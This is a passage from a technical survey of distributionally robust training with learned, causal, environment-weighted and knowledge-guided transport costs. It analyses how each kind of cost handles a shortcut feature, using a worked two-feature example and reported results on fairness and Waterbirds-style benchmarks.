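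No robust training method appears to have used this distance to define its ball. *SAVA* (2024) uses it to estimate how valuable individual training examples are. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge* (2022) builds a separate ball around each class's distribution of inputs, so the labels determine the balls' centers but not the distance used to define them.

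Two other methods apply a class-to-class cost to the network's predictions instead of to the data. *Directional Adversarial Training for Cost Sensitive Deep Learning Classification Applications* (2019) uses it to focus training on the more serious confusions, such as mistaking a cat for a truck. *Wasserstein Adversarial Regularization (WAR) on label noise* (2019) uses it to limit the damage from wrong labels. It bases the cost on numerical representations of the class names, because wrong labels would bias distances between the classes' inputs.

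### Learning the cost from pairs of examples

Blanchet and colleagues, in their 2017 paper on choosing the cost from data, keep the labels fixed and use them to choose the matrix $A$ in the weighted cost. They mark two nearby examples as similar if they have the same label, and mark pairs with different labels as dissimilar. They then solve

$$\min_{A\succeq0}\ \sum_{\text{similar}}(x_i-x_j)^\top A\,(x_i-x_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{\text{dissimilar}}(x_i-x_j)^\top A\,(x_i-x_j)\ge1,$$

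where $A\succeq0$ ensures that no squared distance is negative. The solution keeps similar examples close together while holding dissimilar ones apart. This is a standard problem in metric learning, the field that fits distance functions to data. Robust training then uses $A$ as its transport cost, with a radius chosen by cross-validation.

If only the first of two features affects the label, the learned cost is high along the first feature and low along the second. The weighted-norm penalty in robust training is then heavier on the second feature's coefficient. Statisticians call it adaptive regularisation when each coefficient gets its own penalty and the penalty is larger for features that explain little. Metric learning is one way to set those penalties.

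As written, the problem can be solved by putting all the weight in one direction. Suppose that $A$ is diagonal, with one weight $a_j$ per feature. Let $w_j$ be the sum of squared differences in feature $j$ over the similar pairs, and $b_j$ the sum over the dissimilar pairs. The problem is to minimise $\sum_j a_jw_j$ while keeping $\sum_j a_jb_j$ at 1 or more. Both sums are linear in the weights, so the best solution puts all the weight on the feature with the largest ratio $b_j/w_j$. Every other feature can then be changed at zero transport cost, so a robust linear model cannot use it. With a general matrix, the weight goes to one combination of features. The theorem linking the method to adaptive regularisation excludes such solutions, because it requires a positive cost in every direction. A practical version therefore has to stop the optimisation early or add a small cost in every direction.

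In a follow-up, Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, allow for some of the pairs being wrong. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the fraction $\alpha$ of similar pairs that are farthest apart under the current cost, and the fraction $\alpha$ of dissimilar pairs that are closest together.
2. Learn a new cost from those pairs.

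Another version uses triplets, in which one example should be closer to a second than to a third. The table compares the pair-based version with the original method and with L1-penalized logistic regression.

| Dataset | Training examples | L1 penalty | Learned cost | Robustified, $\alpha=90\%$ | Robustified, $\alpha=50\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 40 | 0.428 ± 0.338 | 0.126 ± 0.034 | 0.126 ± 0.023 | 0.132 ± 0.015 |
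| BN | 20 | 0.340 ± 0.228 | 0.275 ± 0.093 | 0.259 ± 0.086 | 0.288 ± 0.059 |
| QSAR | 80 | 0.755 ± 0.019 | 0.557 ± 0.023 | 0.554 ± 0.019 | 0.579 ± 0.017 |
| Magic | 30 | 0.610 ± 0.050 | 0.571 ± 0.043 | 0.561 ± 0.035 | 0.590 ± 0.029 |
| MB | 30 | 0.910 ± 0.131 | 0.613 ± 0.053 | 0.609 ± 0.044 | 0.623 ± 0.029 |
| SB | 150 | 0.588 ± 0.140 | 0.333 ± 0.023 | 0.331 ± 0.018 | 0.337 ± 0.013 |

*Logistic loss on test data, as mean and standard deviation over 200 random splits of six public datasets, from the follow-up paper.*

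The learned cost gave a lower test loss than the L1 penalty on all six datasets. Accuracy rose on four of them, by 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points, and fell slightly on BN and MB. Neither paper tested robust training with an ordinary Euclidean cost, so some of the gain may come from replacing the L1 penalty with a ridge-type one rather than from learning the weights.

Robustifying the learned cost mainly made the results more consistent. At $\alpha=90\%$, the loss varied less between splits on every dataset, and its average was about the same or slightly lower. At $\alpha=50\%$, the loss varied even less, but its average rose. Blanchet and colleagues interpret this as the results moving towards those of L1, although on every dataset except Magic the loss stayed much closer to that of the original learned cost.

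### What a learned cost does to a shortcut

All of these test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the results don't show what happens when a shortcut fails, but the two-feature example does. Either feature could be the shortcut, so we call them the precise feature (noise variance 0.25) and the noisy feature (noise variance 1). The labels are again +1 and −1.

Suppose the pairs are drawn at random, not just from neighbours. Two examples with the same label have an average squared difference of 0.5 in the precise feature and 2 in the noisy one. For examples with different labels, the averages are 4.5 and 6. The ratio $b_j/w_j$ is therefore 9 for the precise feature and 3 for the noisy one. With one weight per feature, the precise feature gets all the weight, and the model has to drop the noisy feature.

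| Training | Error in training | Error after reversal, noisy feature is the shortcut | Error after reversal, precise feature is the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.17 | 0.39 | 2.39 |
| Learned cost, one weight per feature | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.40 |
| Learned cost, general matrix | 0.17 | 0.39 | 2.39 |

*Mean squared errors of linear regression, at a radius close to zero for the learned costs.*

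The learned cost removes the noisy feature. This is the desired result if the noisy feature is the shortcut, but if the precise feature is the shortcut, the cost removes the core feature, and the error after the reversal is even higher than with ERM. A general matrix instead puts all the weight on a combination in which the precise feature counts four times as much as the noisy one. The ERM model has the same ratio, so a larger radius shrinks both coefficients without changing their ratio.

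The result therefore depends on which feature separates the classes better under a simple distance. On Waterbirds, a metric learned from raw pixels would probably give more weight to the background, since it fills more of the image and differs in colour between water and forest. Changing the background would then have a high transport cost, and the model could keep relying on it.

The robustified version could in principle correct this. Because 5% of each kind of bird in the Waterbirds training set has the mismatched background, about 9.5% of same-label pairs have different backgrounds, and about 9.5% of different-label pairs have the same kind of background. If the background dominates the initial distances, keeping only the hardest 9.5% of each would select exactly these pairs, and the learned cost of changing the background would be close to zero. But with $\alpha$ at 50% or 90%, the background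 agrees with the label in most of the pairs kept.

### Choosing the cost by its effect on the loss

Metric learning fixes the cost before robust training begins, but Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) choose the cost and the model together in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*. They argue that an ordinary ball is often too cautious, because it includes distributions that raise the worst-case loss but are not needed to cover the true distribution. They look for the ball with the lowest worst-case loss among those likely to contain the true distribution.

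Write $B_A$ for the ball of radius $\rho$ under a cost with parameters $A$. The lower level of the problem trains a model for a given ball:

$$\theta_A=\arg\min_\theta\ \sup_{P\in B_A}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

The upper level chooses the ball:

$$\min_A\ \sup_{P\in B_A}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta_A;Z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(Q\in B_A)\ge1-\beta,$$

where $Q$ is the unknown true distribution and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of missing it, such as 10%.

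Since $Q$ is unknown, Ohnemus and colleagues estimate this probability by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets from the original one with replacement. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw several bootstrap datasets, for example 20.
2. Starting with a Euclidean cost, choose the radius so that a share $1-\beta$ of these datasets lies inside the ball.
3. Train the model, then adjust $A$ by gradient descent to lower the worst-case loss, with a penalty if too many bootstrap datasets leave the ball.
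4. Repeat the third step until the worst-case loss stops improving.

Without the coverage requirement, the algorithm could lower the worst-case loss by raising the transport cost of every change, which would shrink the ball towards the training data. In the paper's tests, the ball could exclude the true distribution when the requirement was left out. With the requirement, the ball usually contained the true distribution, but the paper does not prove that the bootstrap estimate guarantees this.

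In their main experiment, they chose investments in three assets to limit the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. They used 50 distributions of returns, with ten datasets drawn from each. On average, learning the cost lowered both the worst-case loss and the loss under the true distribution, with larger gains on smaller datasets. In one two-asset example, the algorithm assigned a higher transport cost to moves towards low returns on both assets. A preliminary test with ten assets gave similar improvements.

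The experiments also covered linear regression with one input, using ten relations and ten datasets for each. Both the worst-case error and the actual error fell on average, for absolute error and for squared error.

A simplified calculation shows what this approach does to the features of a linear model. Suppose that the labels are fixed, that sampling error typically shifts feature $j$ by $s_j$, and that the ball covers this error if $\sum_j a_js_j^2\le\rho$. For given coefficients, the weights that minimise the penalty are proportional to $|\theta_j|/s_j$, and the penalty becomes

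$$\sqrt\rho\,\sqrt{\sum_j\theta_j^2/a_j}=\sum_j s_j|\theta_j|.$$

When sampling errors are equal, the features the model uses most have the highest transport cost. The ridge-type penalty also becomes a weighted LASSO penalty.

Now suppose the precise feature is the shortcut, and each $s_j$ is a tenth of its feature's standard deviation. The ratio of the shortcut's coefficient to the core feature's rises from 4 under ERM to about 4.3, whereas a Euclidean cost lowers it. If the sampling error rises to about 0.65 standard deviations, the core feature's coefficient reaches zero while the shortcut's is still 0.46.

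This behaviour is sensible for sampling error, which Ohnemus and colleagues aim to cover. If future data come from the same distribution as the training data, a precise shortcut is a useful feature and the model should keep it. The experiments with costs learned from pairs were also meant to cover sampling error, and used training sets of only 20 to 150 examples.

A ball can meet the coverage requirement by containing nearly all the bootstrap datasets and still exclude the large change of backgrounds that exposes the shortcut. A bootstrap dataset drawn from the Waterbirds training images usually contains between 41 and 71 waterbirds on land, close to the original 56. Placing half of the waterbirds on land, as in the test set, would take about 560.

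### The symmetry argument

The limitation extends beyond these two ways of learning a cost. Suppose that the core feature $S$ and the shortcut $V$ both equal the label plus independent noise of the same variance, so swapping them leaves the training distribution unchanged. If a rule computes transport costs from this distribution and doesn't depend on the names or order of the features, swapping the features must swap their costs. But the distribution is the same after the swap, so the rule must also return the same costs as before. The two features must therefore have the same cost.

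Robust linear regression then gives both features the same coefficient, $k$. When the shortcut reverses, their contributions cancel and the mean squared error becomes

$$1+2vk^2,$$

where $v$ is the noise variance. This is more than 1 whenever $k$ is not zero, so at every radius the model is either worse than predicting zero or identical to it. With $v=1$, ERM has $k=1/3$ and an error of 1.22.

A rule can break the tie at random, and a neural network's random starting weights may do this in practice. But a random choice is as likely to favour the shortcut as the core feature.

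Exact symmetry is rare, but a similar argument applies without it. The two right-hand columns of the table of learned costs have the same training distribution, but the noisy feature reverses in one and the precise feature reverses in the other. A rule that uses only the training distribution gives the same costs in both cases. Favouring the precise feature gives an error of 0.20 when the noisy feature reverses and 3.40 when the precise feature does, and the training distribution can't be used to predict which shift will happen.

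A rule for real photographs could use other differences, such as position, if the modeller assumes that objects are near the centre and backgrounds near the edges. That would often be enough to tell a bird from a lake, but the assumption comes from the modeller's knowledge of photographs, not from the relation between pixels and labels in the training data.

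## Costs that use known nuisance attributes or several environments

A single training distribution cannot show which of two predictive features will stop being predictive later. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of which attributes should not affect the answer, data collected under several conditions, or a predictor trained on other data. Each of these can be used to set the weights in a transport cost.

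Weights matter only relative to each other and to the radius, so dividing the cost of changing the background by 100 is equivalent to multiplying both the cost of changing the bird and the radius by 100. The methods differ mainly in where the weights come from and how they treat unclassified features.

### Making nuisance changes free

*Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) aims to make classifiers treat people alike if they differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender or race. Its method, SenSR, is modelled on correspondence studies, in which an investigator changes the names on CVs and checks whether the decisions change. In SenSR, an adversary searches for similar changes to the inputs during training.

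The transport cost is

$$c(x,x')=(x-x')^\top(I-P)(x-x'),$$

where $P$ projects onto the span of a set of sensitive directions. Movement along those directions is free, movement in any other direction has the usual squared Euclidean cost, and labels cannot change. As with any feature of zero weight, a robust linear model cannot use the sensitive directions at all.

Yurochkin and colleagues find the directions in two ways. If they know the sensitive attribute for some examples, they fit a linear classifier that predicts it from the other features, and use the classifier's coefficient vectors. They use the attribute only to build the cost, so the final trained model can run without it. If they do not know the attribute, they start from groups of examples that the model should treat alike, such as a list of first names. They subtract each group's average from its examples, which leaves mostly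 nuisance variation, and take the main directions of that variation.

A direction fitted to predict the attribute can also capture part of the core feature when the attribute is strongly correlated with the label. If the background matches the label in every training example of the two-feature regression, predicting the background is the same task as predicting the label, so the fitted direction gives the shortcut four times the weight of the core feature, as ERM does. Removing this direction leaves a model with coefficients of 0.475 on the core feature and −0.119 on the shortcut. Its error is 0.64 in training and 0.39 after the shortcut reverses, compared with 0.50 in both settings for the core-only model. The transport cost overcorrects because it also lets part of the core feature change at no transport cost. Fitting the direction on data where background and label are unrelated would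 avoid this, as would comparing copies of the same bird on different backgrounds.

### The algorithm and the sentiment test

Each training step does the following:

1. Draw a batch of examples.
2. Change each example to raise its loss minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost. The implementation first searches only along the sensitive directions, then in all directions.
3. Raise $\gamma$ if the average cost exceeded the radius, and lower it otherwise.
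4. Update the network on the changed examples.

The third step keeps the adversary near a chosen radius, whereas Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$ in advance. The search still treats each example separately, which wastes transport budget unless the adversary is severely restricted. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for standard adversarial training.

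In one experiment, networks classified words as positive or negative from their GloVe embeddings, which are lists of 300 numbers learned from how words occur in text. An ordinary network reached 95% accuracy, but it scored names typical of white Americans as more positive than names typical of African Americans, and female names as more positive than male ones. Yurochkin and colleagues measured these gaps on 94 names. They took 50 sensitive directions from a list of about 11,000 baby names that included only 32 of the 94. They also tried using the 94 test names as the sensitive directions.

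| Training | Accuracy (%) | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Robust, Euclidean cost | 94 | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Sensitive directions removed from inputs | 94 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, baby names | 94 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, the 94 test names | 93 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

*Differences in average sentiment score, from Yurochkin and colleagues. The cuisine gap compares a sentence about Italian food with the same sentence about Mexican food.*

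The cuisine test contains no names, so it measures whether the effect extends beyond the listed nuisance. The narrow list of test names gave the smallest race and gender gaps, but it gave a cuisine gap almost five times as large as the broad list did. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness over-fitting and warn that expert knowledge can be too specific.

Surprisingly, SenSR also did much better than removing the sensitive directions from the inputs. Fixing the sensitive part of any network's input at one value cannot raise the robust loss, because the adversary could already move every example to that value at zero transport cost. If the search for the worst case is exact, SenSR therefore has no advantage over removing the directions and then training with a Euclidean cost on what remains. The experiments tested removing the directions and training with a Euclidean cost separately, but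 not together. The most likely reason for SenSR's advantage is that names also differ outside the 50 directions, and the Euclidean part of the ball covers some of those differences.

### The income test

The other experiment used the Adult dataset, which has census records for 45,222 people, to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. The sensitive directions were the gender and race entries, plus a direction fitted to predict gender from the other features.

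Yurochkin and colleagues made two copies of each test record, one describing a husband and the other a wife, and measured how often both received the same prediction. The predictions matched for 84.8% of records with an ordinary network, 86.8% after removing the sensitive directions from the inputs, and 93.4% with SenSR. The cost did not list the husband and wife entries as sensitive, but they help to predict gender, so the fitted direction probably covered them in part. SenSR also reduced the typical difference between men and women in the rate of correct predictions from 0.179 to 0.068. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on high and low earners, fell from 82.9% to 78.9%.

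When only the gender and race entries changed, predictions stayed the same for 98.4% of people under SenSR and for everyone under simple removal. The adversary's search was therefore not exact, since an exact one would have forced complete invariance.

### Errors in the learned cost

A learned cost will differ somewhat from the right one. Yurochkin and colleagues bound the difference between the worst-case loss measured on the training set with the learned cost and the worst-case loss on the true distribution with the correct cost. One term in the bound is

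$$\frac{L\,\delta_c D^2}{\sqrt\rho},$$

where $\delta_cD^2$ is the largest error in the cost of any move, $D$ is the largest distance between two inputs, and $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss per unit of distance.

The radius $\rho$ appears in the denominator because a smaller radius goes with a larger penalty parameter $\gamma$, whose best value for the dual problem is at most $L/\sqrt\rho$. The robust surrogate subtracts $\gamma$ times the cost, so an error of $\delta_cD^2$ in the cost changes the surrogate by at most $\gamma\,\delta_cD^2$. Cutting the radius to a quarter doubles the term. The other terms shrink as the training set grows, but this one shrinks only if the estimate of the cost improves.

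Yurochkin and colleagues call the bound crude, and at very small radii it overstates the effect of changing the cost. The robust loss exceeds the ordinary loss by at most $L\sqrt\rho$ under either cost, so the two robust losses differ by at most $L\sqrt\rho$. When $\rho$ is below $\delta_cD^2$, the bound's error term is larger than this limit.

The assumption about slope is more restrictive. Two inputs that differ only along a sensitive direction are at distance zero, so a finite $L$ requires them to have the same loss. With an exact projection, the bound therefore covers only models that ignore the sensitive directions. Giving those directions a small positive weight $a$ avoids the problem, but $L$ then grows as $1/\sqrt a$ for a model that uses them.

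### Costs from causal models

Changing only a person's recorded gender may leave its consequences in other features. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, compute those consequences from a structural causal model, a set of equations that expresses each variable in terms of its causes and an independent noise term. In their example, gender $G$ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and education $E$ and income $I$ follow

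$$E=G+U_E,\qquad I=G+2E+U_I.$$

A man whose education and income are both 1 has noise terms of 0 for education and −2 for income. A woman with the same noise terms would have an education of 0 and an income of −2. The absolute differences in education and income add up to 4, but the causal cost of turning one person into the other is zero because it measures only differences in the noise terms of the non-sensitive variables.

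For a linear predictor, switching gender in this way changes the prediction by $\theta_G+\theta_E+3\theta_I$. A cost that let only the gender entry change for free would force $\theta_G$ to zero, but the predictor could still use education and income as substitutes for gender. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that if the sensitive attribute has an unlimited range, the entire sum must be zero. If the attribute has only two possible values, the predictor can keep some sensitivity to the switch, and the robust loss uses whichever version of each person gives the larger loss. It then adds a penalty on the predictor's sensitivity to the noise terms, here a norm of $(\theta_E+2\theta_I,\ \theta_I)$.

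They tested the method on Adult and on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, with 100 random seeds. They counted people who would get a different decision if they were slightly different, possibly of another gender. Their method had the lowest counts and was slightly less accurate than ERM. But they measured "slightly different" with the causal distance they used in training, which they estimated by fitting linear equations to an assumed causal graph. An error in the graph would therefore affect the training cost and the test in the same way.

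Their bound for an estimated cost also contains an error term, which for a squared cost grows as the radius shrinks. The theory assumes additive noise and no hidden common causes. A hidden common cause would introduce error that more data would not remove.

Another approach restricts which distributions belong to the ball. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, allow only distributions that keep the structural equations and change the noise. Earlier methods kept only the causal graph, so they could turn a weak effect into a strong one. Keeping the equations excludes such unrealistic cases, but it can also exclude the shift that exposes a shortcut. If one equation sets the shortcut equal to the label plus independent noise, reversing the shortcut's relation to the label breaks that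 equation, so no radius would include the reversal, whereas a ball that keeps only the graph could include it.

### Learning weights from several environments

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, do not need anyone to name the nuisance. They use training data from several environments to learn the weights in

$$c_w(x,x')=\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_j-x'_j)^2,$$

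where every $w_j$ is at least 1 and the smallest equals 1. Features with a stable relation to the label should get high weights, and unstable ones should stay near 1.

The weights minimise

$$R(w)=\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m \mathcal L_e(\theta(w))+\alpha\max_{e,e'}\big(\mathcal L_e(\theta(w))-\mathcal L_{e'}(\theta(w))\big),$$

where $\mathcal L_e$ is the ordinary loss in environment $e$, $m$ is the number of training environments and $\theta(w)$ is the model that robust training produces with weights $w$. The first term is the average loss and the second is the largest difference in loss between two environments, multiplied by a chosen constant $\alpha$.

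Training alternates between updating the model and updating the weights. It updates the model with the algorithm of Sinha and colleagues, keeping the weights fixed. To update the weights, it estimates how changing each weight would move the adversarial examples, how that would change the model, and how the new model would change $R$. It then takes a gradient step and moves any weight that has left the permitted range back into it.

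Since no weight is below 1, every change has at least as high a transport cost as under a Euclidean cost, so the new ball lies inside the isotropic one. Fixing the smallest weight at 1 prevents the method from making every feature too costly for the adversary to change.

The difference in loss between environments can reveal a shortcut that the average loss misses. Suppose that two environments are the same size, and that the shortcut equals the label plus noise in the first and is pure noise in the second. In the two-feature example, a model with the ERM coefficients from the first environment has errors of 0.17 and 0.83, while the core-only model has an error of 0.50 in both. Both models have an average error of 0.50, but the gap is 0.67 for the first model and zero for the core-only model. A gap can also arise without a shortcut, because an environment with noisier labels is harder for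 every model.

Liu and colleagues assume that once the stable features are known, the unstable ones add nothing to the prediction. For example, a bird's background would be redundant if the bird were recognised perfectly. But several of their experiments generate the unstable features from the label, so those features do carry extra information about it. The good results in these experiments suggest that the method can work without the assumption, though its theory does not explain why.

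### Regression experiments

Their toy regression has one stable feature $S$ and one unstable feature $V$. The label is $5S+S^2$ plus noise, and $V$ is $\beta$ times the label plus noise. They trained on 180 examples with $\beta=1$ and 20 with $\beta=-0.1$, then tested with $\beta$ from −2 to 2.

ERM gave $V$ a large coefficient and did badly when $\beta$ changed. As the radius increased to 20, isotropic Wasserstein training shrank the coefficients of both $S$ and $V$. Its errors became more even across environments, but its average error was much higher than ERM's. The weighted cost shrank mainly the coefficient of $V$ and left that of $S$ nearly unchanged, which gave the lowest and most even errors of the methods compared. The formula for a weighted penalty predicts this behaviour.

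A harder test used five stable features and five unstable ones, which were generated from the label. The strength of the link between the label and the unstable features varied across ten environments, and the first three were used for training. Another version had nine stable features and one unstable feature. The comparison included invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for finding a representation on which the same final predictor is best in every environment.

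| Method | First training environment | Mildest test shift | Largest test shift | Largest test shift, nine stable and one unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.281 | 0.461 | 0.824 | 0.580 |
| Isotropic Wasserstein | 0.282 | 0.599 | 1.165 | 0.596 |
| IRM | 0.287 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.394 |
| Weighted Wasserstein | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.458 | 0.294 |

*Average prediction errors over 15 runs, from Liu and colleagues. The first three columns are for five stable and five unstable features.*

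The isotropic ball did worse than ERM in every test environment. The weighted cost did best under the largest shift but slightly worse than IRM under the mildest one. It also had the highest error in the first training environment. When there was only one unstable feature, the weighted cost's error hardly changed between training and the largest shift.

In another simulation, Liu and colleagues created the shortcut by selecting which examples to include. With the strongest selection in training, the average error was 0.572 for ERM, 0.532 for the isotropic cost, 0.477 for IRM and 0.452 for the weighted cost. Errors also varied much less between environments with IRM and the weighted cost.

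They then predicted house prices in King County, Washington, from 17 features. They trained on houses built in the early twentieth century and tested on later periods. The weighted method did worse than IRM and the isotropic cost on the oldest houses but better on all the later ones. They also split the Adult dataset into ten demographic groups and trained on data from two. The weighted method had the lowest error in nearly every group. These tests involve real shifts, but the inputs are still tables in which each column has a fixed meaning.

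### Colored MNIST with a weighted cost on learned features

For images, Liu and colleagues used a small convolutional network to extract 128 features from each picture, and defined the transport cost on those features. Their version of Colored MNIST had 20,000 images from one training environment, 500 from another, and 10,000 test images in which the relation between colour and label was reversed.

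| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 0.085 |
| Isotropic Wasserstein on the 128 features | 0.48 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 |
| IRM | 0.51 |
| Weighted Wasserstein on the 128 features | 0.57 |

*Averages over ten runs, from Liu and colleagues.*

The gain over ERM is large mostly because ERM was almost always wrong. A classifier that ignored the image would also have gained more than 40 percentage points. The isotropic result is what one would expect if a large penalty had removed nearly everything the classifier had learned about both colour and shape.

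The labels were flipped at random with probability 0.2, so a classifier that recognised every digit and ignored its colour would score about 0.80. An accuracy of 0.57 is only 7 points better than guessing, out of a possible 30. The grey-image network in the original experiment came close to its ceiling, so the main difficulty is not learning the shapes.

The weighted cost beat the isotropic one by 9 points on the same kind of features, which is some evidence that the weights help. The comparison with IRM is less direct, because IRM and ERM trained the whole network while the two Wasserstein methods trained on features extracted beforehand. If those features mostly encode colour, no set of weights can recover the shape. The method also assigns one weight to each feature, so it cannot separate colour from shape within a feature that mixes them. Liu and colleagues left joint learning of the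 representation and the weights to future work. *Distributionally Robust Learning with Stable Adversarial Training* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an expanded account of the method.

### Protecting an existing predictor

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, take their outside knowledge from a linear model trained on other data, such as a large population database. If $\theta_0$ contains that model's coefficients, the cost is

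$$c(x,x')=\|x-x'\|_2^2+\lambda\,\big(\theta_0^\top(x-x')\big)^2,$$

with labels fixed. A large $\lambda$ makes it expensive to change the old model's prediction. In the strong version $\lambda$ is infinite, and the adversary can move an example only in ways that leave that prediction unchanged.

For linear regression, the strong version gives

$$\Big(\mathrm{RMSE}(\theta)+\sqrt\rho\,\min_{\kappa}\|\theta-\kappa\theta_0\|_2\Big)^2.$$

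The penalty is the distance from the new coefficients to the nearest multiple of the old ones. As the radius grows, it pushes the model towards the best multiple of the old model, whereas an ordinary Euclidean ball pushes it towards zero. The multiple can be negative, so an old model with the wrong sign does no harm. With several old models, the penalty is the distance to the nearest linear combination of them. If they span the whole coefficient space, the adversary cannot move and the method becomes ERM.

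In simulations with 100 features and 50 training examples, Wang and colleagues varied the correlation between the old model's coefficients and the true ones. At a correlation of 0.3, the strong version explained 58.5% of the variance in new data, compared with 39.1% for Trans-Ridge, an existing transfer method, and 10.8% for isotropic Wasserstein training. At 0.95, the strong version and Trans-Ridge both explained about 91%. The finite-$\lambda$ version performed almost identically to the strong one throughout.

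In tests with three equally relevant old models and 50 examples, the method did worse than a competing method, Trans-Lasso, at correlations up to 0.85. At a correlation of 0.7, it explained 56.5% of the variance, compared with 62.8% for Trans-Lasso. In all these tests, the training and test data come from the same distribution, so the results don't show how the method performs when a shortcut learned in training fails on the test data.

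### When the information is wrong or incomplete

The two-feature example shows how much depends on the quality of the information.

| Information behind the cost | Error in training | Error after the shortcut reverses |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.17 | 2.39 |
| Shortcut correctly listed as a nuisance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Core feature listed as a nuisance by mistake | 0.20 | 3.40 |
| Old model that uses only the core feature | 0.50 | 0.50 |
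| Old model that uses the same shortcut | 0.17 | 2.39 |
| Environments in which the shortcut never varies | 0.18 | 2.6 |

*Mean squared errors of linear regression. The radius is close to zero for the listed nuisances, $\sqrt\rho$ is at least 0.71 for the core-only old model and 1 for the environments, and the model with the shared shortcut gives the same result at every radius.*

SenSR needs a list of nuisance attributes, or examples that differ only in those attributes. A nuisance attribute missing from the list keeps its ordinary transport cost, so the model can still use it, as the cuisine test illustrates. Listing a core feature by mistake is worse, because the model then has to drop it and rely on the remaining features.

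The environment method needs data in which the shortcut's relation to the label changes between environments. If the relation stays the same, every set of weights in this example gives the same loss gap, so the choice of weights depends only on the average loss. A weight of about 4 on the shortcut gives the lowest average loss, because the shortcut is the better predictor. Robust training then protects the shortcut. After the reversal, the error is higher than with ERM and more than twice the 1.20 obtained with an isotropic cost at the same radius. Splitting Waterbirds at random into two environments would cause this problem, since about 95% of the birds in each would have the matching background.

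An old model helps against a shortcut only if it does not rely on that shortcut itself. If its coefficients are the same as the ERM coefficients, the knowledge-guided penalty is zero at the ERM solution, and robust training returns that solution however large the radius is. Choosing $\lambda$ by validation on the same kind of data would not reveal the problem.

Backgrounds in photographs are harder to specify than attributes in a table. A background occupies different pixels in each picture, so no fixed list of pixels or single direction in pixel space describes it, but directions in an encoder's feature space may. Pasting one cut-out bird onto many backgrounds gives a group of comparable images of the kind that SenSR uses. The transport cost would then be set to zero along the main directions in which their representations differ. This works only to the extent that the encoder represents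 bird and background separately.

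## Latent-space balls on datasets with a known shortcut

Most tests of latent-space costs change the style of the images, as the digit experiments did, and contain no shortcut that could fail. Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and CelebA do contain one. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs, and the task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. On all three datasets, nearly all of the improvement over ERM comes from labels for the shortcut, and a latent ball adds little unless the minority group itself changes.

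### A ball inside each group

The method of Jo and colleagues extends group DRO. Each group is a combination of label and shortcut value, such as waterbirds on land, so every training image needs a label for both. If $P_g$ is the training distribution of group $g$, the adversary can choose any distribution in

$$\Big\{\sum_g\beta_gQ_g:\ \beta_g\ge0,\ \sum_g\beta_g=1,\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\varepsilon_g\Big\}.$$

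The adversary can choose any group proportions $\beta_g$, so it can make the whole dataset waterbirds on land. It can also move the examples within each group. When $\varepsilon_g=0$, the method is ordinary group DRO.

Distance within a group is the Euclidean distance between outputs of the second-to-last layer of the network being trained. Because the method uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the limit on movement applies to each image separately, as in pointwise adversarial training. The limit is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ for a group of $n_g$ images, since a small sample represents its group less reliably. On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land can each move 7.9 times as far as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

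Each training step does the following:

1. Pick a group at random, then an image from it.
2. Take one gradient step on the image's features to raise the loss, and shorten the move if it is longer than $\varepsilon_g$.
3. Increase the group's weight $\beta_g$ according to the loss at the moved features.
4. Update the network on the moved features, multiplying the loss by $\beta_g$.

With two classes, an exact search in step 2 lowers the true class's lead over the other class by $\varepsilon_g\|w_1-w_2\|$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the final layer's weight vectors. This is the most that a move of length $\varepsilon_g$ can lower it, because the class scores are linear in the features. The worst-case loss is the ordinary loss with that amount subtracted from the lead. Small groups therefore need a larger lead to reach the same loss, but either the bird or the background can produce it, so the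 incentive to stop using the background comes from the group weights.

The network can also weaken this ball by enlarging its features, as with any cost based on the network's own representation.

### How much the ball adds

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Group DRO with latent ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3.4 | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| CelebA | 47.7 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
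| Colored MNIST, minority digits rotated | – | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds, new species in minority group | – | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA, glasses in minority group | – | 59.8 | 72.1 |

*Worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, from Jo and colleagues.*

On the original datasets, group DRO improves on ERM by 28 to 70 percentage points, and the ball adds another 0.2 to 1.1, less than 3% of the total improvement on each dataset. The largest of these added gains, 1.1 points on CelebA, is smaller than the 1.3-point spread between group DRO runs. Some baseline figures also come from earlier papers, so differences this small may reflect other details of training.

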